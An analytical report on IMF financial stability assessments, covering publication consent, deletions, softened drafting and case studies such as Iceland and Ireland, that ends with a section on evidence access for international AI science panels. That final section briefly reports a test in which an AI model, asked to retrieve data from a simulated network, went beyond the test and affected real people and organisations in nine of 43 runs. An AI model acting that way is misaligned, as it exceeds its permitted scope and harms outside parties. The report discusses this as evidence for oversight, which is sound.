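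The IMF justifies the stronger presumption on the grounds that loan reports matter to markets and to public scrutiny of its lending. Largely the same argument could be made for an FSSA on a large financial centre, whose weaknesses may matter more to other countries than a small loan does. But a country that refuses to publish its FSSA does not lose any money. Even a borrower could in principle publish its loan report and withhold its FSSA, because the stronger presumption applies only to the loan report.

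With a loan, the IMF still holds money that the country wants, but by the time a country decides whether to publish its FSSA, the authorities already have the team's findings and advice.

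## How often countries consent and what is removed

Most countries agree to publish their FSSAs, although a country loses no money by keeping its FSSA private. The IMF published 77 of the 90 FSSAs that its Executive Board discussed from 2014 to 2022.

### Publication rates since 2006

The IMF counts a report as published if it came out within six months of the end of the year in which the Board discussed it, and as unpublished if it came out later. A report discussed in January therefore had almost 18 months to come out, while one discussed in December had about six.

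| Year of Board discussion | FSSAs discussed | Published | Rate | Average wait for those published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–08 | 60 | 36 or 38 | 63% | 84 days |
| 2009–12 | 70 | 51 | 73% | 52 days |
| 2013 | 11 | 9 | 82% | 28 days |
| 2014–22 | 90 | 77 | 86% | 25 days |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 14 days |

(The rate of 63 per cent for 2006–08 would mean 38 reports, but the IMF lists only 36 as published, which would be 60 per cent.)

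The 2023 figures come from Mandel and colleagues, who count reports published up to June 2024. The Board adopted its new consent deadlines in November 2024, so the figures cannot show whether the deadlines have made a difference.

The rate jumps around from year to year because there are so few reports:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
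| Discussed | 16 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Published | 13 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Rate | 81% | 78% | 92% | 69% | 100% | 91% | 88% | 100% | 88% |

The IMF published nine of the 13 FSSAs that its Board discussed in 2017 (69 per cent) and all nine of those it discussed in 2018. The rate rose only because the Board discussed four fewer reports in 2018.

### Why the rate rose

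The publication rate rose by 13 percentage points between 2009–12 and 2014–22. If every country in a period had the same chance of publishing and each decided independently, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.729 × 0.271 ÷ 70 + 0.856 × 0.144 ÷ 90), or about 6.5 points, which gives a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to 25 points. Countries may therefore have become much more willing to publish, or hardly more willing at all. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the same countries are assessed again every five years and may tend to make the same choice each time.

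The IMF links the improvement to the Board's 2009 decision to presume that countries will publish their FSSAs, but the timing does not fit very well. According to the IMF, the Board concluded that review on 17 December 2009, which was too late to affect most of that year's reports. If the presumption had changed many governments' minds, the publication rate should have started to rise in 2010. Countries published 12 of the 16 FSSAs from 2009 (75 per cent) and 39 of 54 over the next three years (72 per cent).

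The average wait for publication fell from 114 days for the 2009 reports to 16 days for the 2012 reports, so the presumption may have led countries that were going to publish anyway to do so sooner. But the wait had risen to 58 days by 2015, so even this effect is uncertain.

Another possible reason is that the mix of countries reviewed changed. Advanced economies published all their Article IV and lending reports in every year from 2009 to 2023, and many of them are on the list of jurisdictions required to take part in FSAPs since 2010. The IMF does not give separate FSSA publication rates for required and voluntary reviews. Suppose, though, that jurisdictions on the list always publish and the others do so 60 per cent of the time. The overall rate would be 73 per cent if about a third of the reports came from listed jurisdictions and 86 per cent if about two-thirds did, without any country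 changing its behaviour.

The actual change in the mix could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Between the 2014 and 2021 reviews of the programme, 32 of the 71 assessments were required. Under the same assumptions, that share would produce an overall rate of 78 per cent.

Countries also became more open about other reports over the same period. The publication rate rose from 89 to 94 per cent for stand-alone Article IV reports and from 82 to 90 per cent for their background papers. A presumption about FSSAs cannot explain either change. Governments may also have become less nervous about reports on their banks as the 2008 crisis receded. The presumption probably contributed to the rise in FSSA publication, but the figures do not show how much.

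### Why borrowers publish more

Countries published 99 per cent of the 544 stand-alone lending reports from 2014 to 2022 and all 81 from 2023, probably because borrowers normally have to agree to publication before they get a loan.

But borrowers were already publishing 91 per cent of these reports in 2006–08 and 95 per cent in 2009–12. The IMF extended the condition to all lending reports only in 2013, and accepts that this had a limited effect. Borrowers are not an unusually open group of countries either. Most are emerging or low-income economies, and all 56 of the stand-alone Article IV reports missing from 2014–22 came from such economies. Borrowers more likely publish because they want other lenders and investors to see that the IMF supports their plans. A country with an FSSA may not have this reason to publish.

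### Which reports are missing

The IMF's statistics do not identify the 13 FSSAs from 2014–22 that remained unpublished. For 2023, Mandel and colleagues list five members with an unpublished Article IV report or FSSA: Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe. They do not say which kind of report each country left unpublished, but they count four Article IV reports and one FSSA in total, so each country accounts for one. Panama is the only one of the five that published another report from that year. Since a country rarely has two Article IV consultations in one year, the missing FSSA was probably Panama's, though it may have come out after June 2024.

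More is known about which countries withhold other reports. Of the 1,628 Article IV and lending reports from 2014–22, 65 were not published in time. Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Brunei, Oman and Turkmenistan accounted for 27 of them. Azerbaijan, Djibouti, Dominica, Ecuador, Tajikistan and the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union also had at least two each. None of these 11 is on the list for required stability assessments, so it is a little more likely that most of the missing FSSAs came from voluntary reviews.

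The available figures do not link publication to what the reports found, so they cannot confirm that the unpublished FSSAs describe the weakest financial systems. Some governments may be secretive in general. Brunei, a rich oil exporter, repeatedly kept its Article IV reports private, and failing banks need not have been the reason.

Even a few unpublished reports could distort the public record, though. Suppose that 20 of the 90 FSSAs from 2014–22 found serious weaknesses. If the 13 unpublished reports were a random selection, about three of them would be among those 20, and 17 of the 77 published reports (22 per cent) would describe serious weaknesses. If all 13 were among the 20, only seven published reports (9 per cent) would. A researcher who used published FSSAs to estimate how common weak systems are could therefore get less than half the true figure, even though 86 per cent of the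 reports were published.

### Why countries withhold reports

The IMF checked whether countries had withheld reports because it would not delete sensitive passages. It looked at the 65 unpublished Article IV and lending reports, a group that does not include FSSAs. In 34 cases the country had requested no changes, and in another 17 the IMF had approved every change. It had rejected a deletion in only three. The IMF concluded that worries about markets or about revealing policies too early were not a major reason for withholding reports.

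That conclusion is too strong, because a government that has already decided to keep a report private has no reason to ask for deletions, however alarming it finds the text. The figures do show that few countries withheld a report after losing an argument about deletions.

The IMF's refusal to change a report may have affected publication more in the most serious disputes. From 2014 to 2022, countries asked the IMF's management to consider 26 requests for changes to reports, one of them about an FSSA. Countries published all 11 reports for which the IMF accepted the change or agreed on an alternative. When management upheld the refusal, countries published nine reports and withheld four.

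The IMF surveyed finance ministries and central banks in 2023, and 74 of the 190 replied. About 23 per cent of those who answered said that political sensitivities had made it at least slightly harder to consent to publication, compared with about 11 per cent who said the same of worries about leaks. Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion, so a government that fears it can avoid it only by withholding the whole report.

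### Deletions and corrections

FSSAs attract about as many requests for deletions as other reports, but the IMF approves far fewer of them:

| 2014–22 | FSSAs | Article IV and lending reports |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests per report | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the type |
| Deletion requests approved | 27% | 64% |
| Correction requests per report | 7.2 | 3.1 to 8.9, depending on the type |
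| Correction requests approved | No exact figure, but similar | 87% |

(The IMF leaves 2020 and 2021 out of most of its deletion averages because there were so few requests in those years.)

The annual figures imply 30 to 35 deletion requests for FSSAs over the nine years, of which the IMF approved about nine, so at most about nine of the 77 published FSSAs had text deleted. The approval rate may be low because much of the content of FSSAs is about hypothetical crises, and such analysis seldom meets the tests for deletion.

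These counts don't measure how much text was deleted. The 14 pages that *Le Temps* reported missing from Lebanon's FSSA could have been one deletion or several. More recent figures are of little use for FSSAs because Mandel and colleagues count FSSAs together with background papers and several other kinds of document. Across all of these documents, the IMF approved three of 21 deletion requests in 2022 and none of the six in 2023.

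The longer record for Article IV and lending reports covers the financial crisis. The share published with deletions rose from 10 per cent in 2006–08 to 21 per cent in 2009–12, then fell to 12 per cent. Among advanced economies, a quarter of the reports from 2009–12 had text about the financial sector removed, compared with 6 per cent in the later period. The public therefore got the least complete account of banks in rich countries during and just after the crisis, when it probably needed one most.

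Mandel and colleagues report that about 15 per cent of these reports in 2023 had deletions, not counting some routine ones in debt assessments. This appears to be a mistake, because they give rates of 2 per cent for advanced economies and 13 per cent for all others, and the overall rate cannot be higher than both. The figures make sense as counts, since 2 reports plus 13 is 15, or about 7 per cent of the 207 published.

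Corrections are much more common, appearing in about three-quarters of published Article IV and lending reports. Excluding typing errors, 52 per cent of correction requests from 2018–22 concerned factual mistakes, 41 per cent concerned ambiguous wording and 7 per cent concerned the description of the authorities' views. FSSAs had about seven correction requests each, which suggests that officials read them closely.

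### Whether the IMF treats countries alike

The IMF found little difference between groups of countries in how often it approved changes to Article IV and lending reports. It approved 65 per cent of deletion requests from both advanced and emerging economies and 62 per cent from low-income countries. Rates for the G7 and G20 countries were close to those for other countries. Approval rates for deletions varied much more by region, from 22 to 85 per cent, but some regions made few requests. In Asia, four reports accounted for 43 of the 54 rejections.

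Similar approval rates do not prove equal treatment, because one group might make better requests than another. IMF staff therefore also re-examined a fifth of the requests from 2019, 2021 and 2022, including some for FSSAs. They focused on deletions and corrections of ambiguous wording, which are the most open to argument. They concluded that the IMF should have rejected four of the corrections it had approved, or about 1 per cent of those in the sample, and two of the deletions, or about 5 per cent. In a similar exercise for the 2013 review, the figure for corrections was 10 per cent.

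Two mistakes at a rate of 5 per cent imply a sample of about 40 deletions. With so few, the true error rate could be from below 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and staff acknowledged that they had too few cases to detect bias towards any group. The Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, which wrote the paper, also approves the changes, so it was in effect assessing its own decisions. A review by an outsider with access to the same requests would be more convincing.

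The counts also leave out many requests. Just over half of the country mission chiefs who answered the IMF survey said they screened the authorities' requests before submitting them for approval. Of those who did, about a quarter rejected more than half of the requests. The official approval rates therefore overstate how often the authorities get the deletions they ask for. Only 12 per cent of the executive directors who answered thought the IMF had approved all or most of their countries' deletion requests.

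In 2023, 37 per cent of Directors believed that the IMF applied its publication policy unevenly, down from 50 per cent in 2013. Only 4 per cent of national authorities shared this view.

### Whether staff soften reports before the Board sees them

Deletion counts don't measure how much staff soften a report while drafting it. Suppose an economist wants to write that "supervisors let two large banks hide their losses", but expects the authorities to object and instead writes that "supervisors could strengthen their checks on problem loans". The authorities then have no reason to ask for a deletion, and the report is counted as published in full. The fall in deletions after 2012 could therefore mean that governments had become more open or that staff had become more cautious. The Board would also get the weaker sentence, and directors might never learn that staff had considered a stronger one.

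The best available evidence comes from the IMF's 2023 surveys. The most useful respondents were mission chiefs, because they are responsible for the drafts. Of 148 mission chiefs, 109 replied. Their answers were about country reports in general, so they are only indirect evidence about FSSAs.

| What mission chiefs reported | At least slightly | To some or a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the authorities or directors had watered down the report | 26% | 10% |
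| Pressure from the IMF's own reviewers or managers had watered it down | 17% | 6% |
| The prospect of publication had made it harder to be candid | 29% | 8% |
| The need to keep good relations with the authorities had done so | 47% | 15% |
| The sensitivity of the subject had done so | 48% | 17% |

Staff do seem to soften some of what they write, partly because it may be published. But mission chiefs more often blamed the need for good relations and the sensitivity of the subject, which would affect a private report too. Making every report secret would probably not make staff fully candid, and it would prevent outsiders from criticising weak reports.

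The need for consent might lead staff to tone down a report so that the government will agree to publish it. In the directors' survey, 37 per cent of respondents thought that the risk of a refusal had put at least slight pressure on staff to water down their messages. That was about seven people, and they represent the governments that give or refuse consent. Among the authorities, 48 per cent thought that political sensitivities had diluted reports on their countries at least slightly, though some of that dilution may have had nothing to do with consent.

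Of the 11 mission chiefs who answered about a G20 country, five (45 per cent) said outside pressure had watered down their report at least slightly, compared with 23 per cent of the others. The group is tiny, but the result is worrying for FSAPs because nearly all G20 countries have to take part. But an FSAP team leader may not have to work with the same officials again for five years, and so may find it easier to be blunt than a mission chief who returns every year.

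These surveys rely on people to recognise and admit their own caution. Mission chiefs may have understated it because giving in to pressure would reflect badly on them, and directors who want looser rules have a reason to overstate it. A better test would compare early internal drafts with the reports that went to the Board and check whether criticism disappeared more often when the authorities seemed reluctant to publish. Only the IMF or an evaluator with access to its files could run this test.

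## Judging whether the assessments found the risks that mattered

An FSAP team can write a blunt report, and the country can publish all of it, and the team may still have missed the weakness that later brings down the banks. The programme exists partly to make financial crises rarer and milder, but nobody can count the crises it has prevented. Evaluators have to settle for narrower measures:

| Measure | Good evidence | How it can mislead |
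|---|---|---|
| The team identified the risk in time | A specific warning while the authorities could still act | With hindsight, one line in a long list of risks can look like a warning |
| The country adopted the advice | New laws, stricter supervision, more bank capital | The authorities may have planned these steps anyway |
| The public understood more | Investors, journalists and legislators used the findings | Counts of mentions do not show what readers learned |

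### Why a crisis after a good report proves little

A favourable report means that a crisis is unlikely but still possible. Suppose a careful team gives favourable reports only to countries with a 2 per cent chance of a crisis in the next five years, while a careless team gives them to countries whose average chance is 6 per cent. The careful team should still expect one crisis for every 50 favourable reports. A reader who at first thought a team was equally likely to be careful or careless, and then saw a crisis follow its favourable report, should put the chance that it was careless at 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 75 per cent, which justifies suspicion but does not prove carelessness.

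A good warning can also look like a false alarm, for example when a team warns of a property crash, the supervisor makes banks raise capital and no bank fails. IMF staff, replying to a critical evaluation in 2011, argued that a push to emphasise risks more often would have to be weighed against more false alarms, and could lead teams to list risks as a formality. A team that lists twenty risks in every report will nearly always have included the one that occurs.

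It is more useful to ask what the team knew about the weakness that caused the failure, and what it did with that knowledge. There are four likely explanations for a failed review, and each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Missing data | The weakness was not visible in the figures the team could get |
| Weak analysis | The figures showed the weakness, but the team did not test it or misjudged its effect |
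| Softened wording | Drafts, private messages or companion reports were blunter than the final text |
| Ignored advice | The team gave a clear warning in time, and the authorities did not act on it |

### The 2006 evaluation

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office studies the institution's work separately from the staff who do it. Its *Report on the Evaluation of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Goldsbrough, Kaufman and colleagues, 2006) examined 25 FSAPs in depth. The evaluators chose a mix of early and recent reviews, covering simple and complex financial systems in different regions. For each, they filled in the same detailed template and rated parts of the work on a four-point scale. They also read newer reviews to check whether their conclusions still held, surveyed officials and staff (about 53 per cent replied), and interviewed rating agencies, investment banks and fund managers.

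They judged the programme favourably overall. It had deepened the IMF's understanding of countries' financial systems, and its most common benefit was an expert second opinion. But several of the faults they found would matter two years later. Many teams reported stress test results without explaining the limits of their data and methods, so their messages about the banks' strength were too simple. Some teams avoided testing politically sensitive shocks, such as a government default. Many paid too little attention to problems that could spread across borders.

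The ratings measure how thorough and clear the reviews were, not how accurate they were. An evaluator can see from a report whether the team tested a fall in property prices, but may not learn whether the test was accurate until prices actually fall. Goldsbrough and colleagues accepted that they could not attribute final outcomes to the FSAP. They found the largest effects on policy debate where governments were already committed to reform, and some of those governments would probably have made the same changes without an FSAP.

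The most dramatic failure the evaluators found was in the Dominican Republic, where banks fell into crisis less than a year after the FSAP. The FSSA contained important messages, but they did not get into the Article IV report, and the Executive Board did not pick them up. The evaluators attributed such lapses partly to the cautious language of most FSSAs and partly to country economists and directors who were used to discussing budgets and exchange rates.

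### The argument about data after 2008

By the 2006 evaluation, between 20 and 25 per cent of the countries that the programme was most meant to cover, those with large or vulnerable financial systems, had not volunteered. The United States turned down repeated requests to take part between 2004 and 2007. In its 2011 report on the run-up to the crisis, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office regretted the US refusal, but doubted that an FSAP would necessarily have found the problem, given how FSAPs had performed elsewhere. In February 2006, for instance, an FSAP team in the United Kingdom noted the growth of subprime mortgages and of banks' reliance on market funding, but still called the banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies".

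*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Wagner, 2010), written for the same evaluation, reviewed the IMF's advice to 40 economies and found that most FSAPs in advanced countries had not warned effectively about the risks that mattered. Teams had chosen shocks that were too mild and had overlooked banks' concentration in property and their need for short-term funding. When teams did consider a global shock, it was usually a collapse of the dollar, but during the crisis investors moved their money into dollars.

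The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that a lack of data was a problem but not a core reason for the failure. Staff had ignored or misread figures they already had, including those on credit growth and household debt. In April 2008 they estimated the financial sector's losses without access to any more data. They had also given clearer warnings to emerging economies, some of which had poorer statistics. The office put more weight on groupthink among economists who believed that advanced financial markets could largely regulate themselves.

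IMF staff disagreed. They said their analysis had suffered severely from a lack of data on individual banks' balance sheets, the risks banks kept off them and the links between institutions. Such data could have shown whether securitisation (bundling loans and selling them to investors) was spreading risk or concentrating it. They added that supervisors had resisted sharing data on globally important institutions.

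In 2009, IMF staff applied a new method for spotting vulnerable advanced economies to data that had been available in 2006. It rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as having a high risk of crisis in 2007. The result is less impressive because staff designed the method with hindsight, but it suggests that public and national figures were enough to raise an alarm about those countries. Those figures would not have shown which banks would fail or how the losses would spread.

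The lack of data also did harm by making staff reluctant to challenge officials in the largest financial centres. Staff believed those officials' confidence rested on bank-level information the IMF had not seen. Some of that confidence was misplaced, but staff had no good way to check it without the figures. The evaluation office described this reluctance but did not count it as a data problem.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that many country officials thought the IMF had done no worse than others at foreseeing the crisis. That is a fair defence of an economic forecaster, but a weaker one of a programme whose main advantage over outside analysts is supposed to be its access to officials and their files.

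### Iceland, 2008

IMF staff visited Iceland from 23 June to 4 July 2008 and finished an update of the country's FSSA on 19 August. The Executive Board discussed Iceland on 10 September. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in early October, and the IMF published the update on 8 December (Central Bank of Iceland, *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland*, 2008). The 89 days between the Board meeting and publication were about average for the period, but the delay meant depositors could read the update only after the banks had failed.

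The update mixed warnings with reassurance. The IMF's *Iceland* (2008) warned that the banks' capital, though above the legal minimum, "may not provide adequate buffers" in the conditions of that summer. But as Wagner points out, it also said that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". It treated the banks' new deposits from savers abroad as a better source of funding and mentioned only in passing that these savers might withdraw their money quickly.

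The team used the figures that the banks reported, and the banks looked sound on those figures. At about the same time, the four largest banks all passed the regular test run by Iceland's own supervisor, according to the Central Bank of Iceland. That test checked whether a bank's capital would stay above 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets if shares, bonds and the currency fell and bad loans rose. It did not check whether anyone would still lend to the bank.

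Funding failed first. The banks had borrowed heavily on international markets, and after those markets froze they could not replace the loans that fell due. The figures that showed this danger were public. In a notice on the September Board meeting, the IMF (2008) put the financial sector's assets at over 1,000 per cent of GDP and the country's external debt at 550 per cent. Insuring the three banks' debt against default cost almost 10 per cent of its value a year. Because the banking system was ten times the size of the economy, a loss of only 5 per cent of its assets would have equalled half of GDP. If the government had borrowed to cover that loss, its debt would have nearly tripled.

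The poor quality of the banks' loans, however, was partly hidden. The IMF's *Iceland Ex Post Evaluation*, a review of the rescue loan, says that a brief attempt to nationalise one bank revealed how severe the problems were. The IMF also found that opaque lending between the banks and related holding companies had "helped mask poor asset quality".

An invented example shows how this can make a stress test unreliable. A bank reports capital of 100 million. It raised 30 million of that by selling shares to a holding company, which borrowed the money from the same bank and whose only asset is those shares. If the shares become worthless, the company cannot repay the loan, so the bank has only 70 million to absorb other losses. A team that sees only the total capital and a loan marked as sound will start every scenario with 100 million instead of 70 million.

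Researchers could later see much more, because data became public when parliament lifted bank secrecy laws to investigate the crash. *The rise, the fall, and the resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017) used these data to trace how the banks had raised their money and where it had gone. As a condition of its IMF loan, Iceland also agreed to have an outside expert examine its rules on connected lending, large exposures and cross-ownership, which Jannari (2009) covers.

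The evidence therefore points to weak analysis of the banks' size and funding, and to missing or misleading data on their loans. But the team had some reason to be suspicious of the loans too, because investment banks and other outside analysts had already criticised the cross-ownership.

There is less support for the other explanations. Staff may have softened the update for fear of starting a run, but their Article IV report, issued the same month, described a dangerous outlook. Wagner attributed the difference between the two documents to poor coordination within the IMF. The authorities also deserve little blame for ignoring the Board's advice of 10 September to build up capital and liquidity, since they had less than a month to follow it. A year earlier, IMF staff had told them that the banks appeared well placed to withstand large shocks.

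### Ireland, 2006

The FSAP team's return to Ireland in 2006 left more time to act on its findings. The IMF's *Ireland* (2006) concluded that the financial sector had continued to perform well since its first review in 2000, though some economic risks could affect the quality of banks' assets. It called the outlook "positive", found that institutions had enough capital to cover a range of shocks, and treated their varied market funding as a strength.

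Two years later, Irish property prices were falling, banks faced heavy losses on loans to developers, and foreign lenders were withdrawing their money. The state guaranteed the banks' debts in September 2008 and eventually needed an IMF loan.

IMF staff had warned about Irish banks' exposure to an overheated property market, and according to the IMF, directors considered in 2006 that an abrupt correction could not be ruled out. But staff misjudged what such a correction would do to the banks, mainly because their analysis was weak. More detail on loans to individual developers might have changed the result, but the evaluation office found that teams in advanced economies generally received the information they asked for. The Irish team's main crisis scenario was a sharp rise in euro interest rates, and more data would not have made that a test of what happened.

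The wording of the reports may have contributed. IMF staff acknowledged in 2009 that FSAPs in advanced countries often lacked candour, perhaps because team members wanted to avoid conflict with officials. Reports tended to put something positive before any mention of risk. But there is no sign that the team in Dublin was privately much more pessimistic than its report suggested.

The authorities acted on at least some of the advice. In *Ireland*, the IMF's Article IV report of the same year, staff recorded that the regulator had raised the risk weights on mortgages that were large relative to the value of the home, so banks had to hold more capital against them. This was consistent with the FSAP team's advice. But according to Wagner, staff did not press for any tightening beyond what the authorities had proposed. A table of recommendations would list this one as implemented, even though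 the measure fell far short of saving the banks.

### Warnings that did not prevent trouble

In May 2007 an FSAP team in Switzerland came much closer to identifying the coming crisis. It drew attention to the high leverage and foreign exposure of the two largest banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, and to the harm that a fall in American house prices could do. The team wrote that the banking sector was so large that Switzerland needed "extraordinary" regulators, not just good ones. Its stress tests still suggested that the banks would cope, but UBS needed a state rescue in 2008. In the 2007 Article IV report, staff played down the team's concerns and left out its recommendation to strengthen supervision of the two banks, particularly of their liquidity.

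In this case, comparing the two reports gives direct evidence that the wording was softened. The softening happened between one IMF document and another, so counting the deletions that the Swiss authorities requested would not have detected it.

Latvia received some of the clearest warnings of the period. Staff became more alarmed each year from 2004, and an FSAP update in March 2007 supported their concerns. But staff and the authorities then disagreed over how to describe the exchange rate, and the IMF did not issue the 2007 Article IV report. The dispute made it harder for the authorities to take in the warnings. The warnings were sound, and Latvia's economy shrank by 18 per cent in 2009.

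The later case of Lebanon differs again, because the team had found the weakness and had figures for it. The team's leaked 2016 aide-mémoire described the shortfall in the central bank's reserves, and the pages missing from the published FSSA reportedly warned that most banks would run short of liquidity in a crisis. In late 2019, the banks began to lock depositors out of their accounts.

The authorities seem to have ignored the advice, at least on the points that leaked, since they had received it more than three years before the banks closed their doors. Missing data and weak analysis therefore explain little of what went wrong. It is less certain that following the advice would have prevented the crisis, because the government's own debts were part of the problem. The published report also seems to have omitted a finding that would have mattered to savers. The rules may have allowed this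 deletion, since a warning about liquidity could have started the run it described. But without the finding, the public could not put pressure on the officials who already knew about it.

### The 2019 evaluation

The evaluation office returned to the subject in its January 2019 study of financial surveillance. The relevant findings, which the IMF summarised in a background paper for its 2021 review, suggest that the programme's benefits vary by country. The Chinese authorities used the FSAPs of 2011 and 2017 as a critical input into their decisions, and Nigeria's FSAP helped to strengthen its regulation. In advanced economies, where supervisors already do sophisticated analysis, the main benefits were a trusted adviser, encouragement for agencies to cooperate, and warnings against loosening the rules adopted after 2008.

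The evaluators rated the financial analysis in FSAPs above that in Article IV reports, but thought that reviews held years apart were badly suited to catching risks that change fast. The follow-up figures support their view. In the year of an FSAP, 90 per cent of Article IV reports discussed the conclusions of its stress tests. That fell to 47 per cent a year later and 15 per cent after two years. For countries on the five-year list, most Article IV reports therefore don't discuss the latest stress tests for much of each cycle.

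### Whether countries carry out the advice

In the survey for the 2021 review, almost 95 per cent of the national authorities that replied said they had partially or fully implemented their FSAP's recommendations. These officials were assessing their own work, and "partially" can cover anything from a nearly finished law to a working group. Later FSAP teams also recorded what had happened to earlier recommendations, and their figures from reviews in 2014 to 2018 were somewhat lower for countries that were neither advanced economies nor on the required list. Those teams are a better source than the officials, but they work for the institution that gave the advice.

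Even an accurate implementation rate would be a poor measure of an FSAP's effect. Suppose a team makes 20 recommendations, 12 of which the authorities had already planned, and the authorities carry out those 12 and three more. The rate is 75 per cent, but the team can have changed the decision on only three, though it may have sped up the other 12. And if one of the five recommendations not carried out was to limit lending to property developers, it could matter more than all the others together. IMF staff acknowledged that authorities may already have planned the measures they carry out. They also noted the opposite problem, that a rejected recommendation may still start a useful debate.

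Authorities that had not acted on recommendations cited a lack of political support, limited capacity, technical disagreement, and sometimes that their FSAP was too recent. Large financial centres cited disagreement more often than other countries did, and lack of capacity less often. A supervisor that disagrees with the IMF may have considered its advice carefully, and the reassuring reports of 2006 show that the IMF can be wrong.

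### Public attention and markets

The IMF counted press references to FSAPs in a news database from 2003 to 2019 and found a rising trend, with a peak in 2017, when it published its reviews of China and Spain. It also reported growing Google search interest in the term "FSSA". The search measure is close to worthless because FSSA is also the abbreviation for Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration, which handles health insurance and food benefits for people on low incomes. Many of the searches were probably for that agency.

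Officials see little effect on public discussion. In the 2019 survey, 80 per cent of authorities said that their FSAP had encouraged discussion among the country's financial agencies and 62 per cent said that it had done so with the rest of government, but only 10 per cent said the same of discussion with the public. About three-quarters of the stability reports that central banks published within a year of an FSAP referred to its findings. Some FSSAs reach new readers only after a crisis. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2016), reprinted extracts from the 2006 update in the evidence for its banking inquiry.

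Investors seem to learn little from the reports. In 2006, Goldsbrough and colleagues concluded from their interviews that FSSAs had a modest effect on market participants' views, though rating agencies used them somewhat more than others did. They found that the effect was greatest in countries that published little else, and that a country's refusal to take part or to publish was perhaps the most significant signal. The later evaluation found that market participants had limited awareness of FSAPs of advanced economies and were more interested in those of China and Malaysia.

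Interviews can show whether investors read a report but not whether banks became safer. The required reviews would allow a more convincing study, because listed countries are due for one every five years whether or not their banks are in trouble. A researcher could compare how banks' capital and funding changed after a review with how they changed in listed countries whose next review was not yet due. The same comparison would be misleading for countries that volunteer, because a government may ask for an FSAP when it has already decided on reforms.

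### Whether private advice works unseen

Defenders of the programme can answer that the press never reports its most important effects. A team might persuade a central bank governor to force one weak bank to raise capital, and if that works, there is nothing to report. Goldsbrough and colleagues found some support for this, concluding that in many countries the team's conversations with senior policymakers had been more valuable than the final report.

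For the years before 2008, evaluators could check whether staff had been franker in private than in public. Wagner interviewed national authorities and read internal documents, and found that, with a few exceptions, the IMF had raised much the same concerns privately as publicly. The evaluation office found the same for confidential Board sessions on the world economy. These checks covered the IMF's country work in general rather than FSAPs specifically, and they could have missed conversations that nobody recorded. But they make it unlikely that FSAP teams gave private warnings to the advanced economies whose published assessments were reassuring.

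IMF staff were better at spotting risks in some emerging economies. In late 2006 they secretly simulated a crisis in one of the countries they considered most vulnerable, using its actual figures. In the simulation, foreign money stopped flowing in, much as it did in the real crisis, and the country had to ask the IMF for a loan. An evaluator with access to the IMF's internal work made the simulation public four years later, without naming the country.

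## Getting confidential evidence to an international AI science panel

An FSAP team that wants a bank's loan figures can ask the bank supervisor, which already has them, but an international panel on AI would often have to ask the company it was assessing. Two such panels exist, and both work mainly from published research.

### The existing panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write an annual report, and shorter briefs when they think these are needed. Their task is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military by "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

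The panel's members may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives them no right to unpublished documents, models or test results. It also has no rules for handling confidential material that a developer volunteers. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in 2027, which would be an obvious time to add a right of access and confidentiality rules.

The Secretary-General picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

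The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. It cites more than 380 sources, including academic papers, public test scores, news stories and a company blog post. The members acknowledged the limits of this evidence, writing that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance that the models are safe therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

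The International AI Safety Report has a mandate from the governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs it too. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated an adviser, while the independent experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. The latest edition came out on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI. The report also synthesises existing evidence, and its experts appear to have no right to developers' files, since a government doesn't promise any data by nominating an adviser.

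### What a panel would need and who holds it

Much of the evidence that matters most for judging AI's risks is not public:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation results | How often a model failed, in how many attempts and under what conditions | The developer; a government institute or outside evaluator for the tests it ran |
| Incident records | What a model did to real systems, and how long it took anyone to notice | The developer; sometimes the tester or the victim |
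| Internal models and their use | What unreleased models can do, and how much of the developer's research they carry out | The developer, and any evaluators it lets in |
| Safeguard tests | How easily users get round the protections, and what the developer's monitoring misses | The developer; institutes and evaluators in part |

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows why a panel would want full results. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The rate was 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent range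 of about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. A panel told only of "nine incidents" could not tell how often the model did this, because it would not know the total number of runs.

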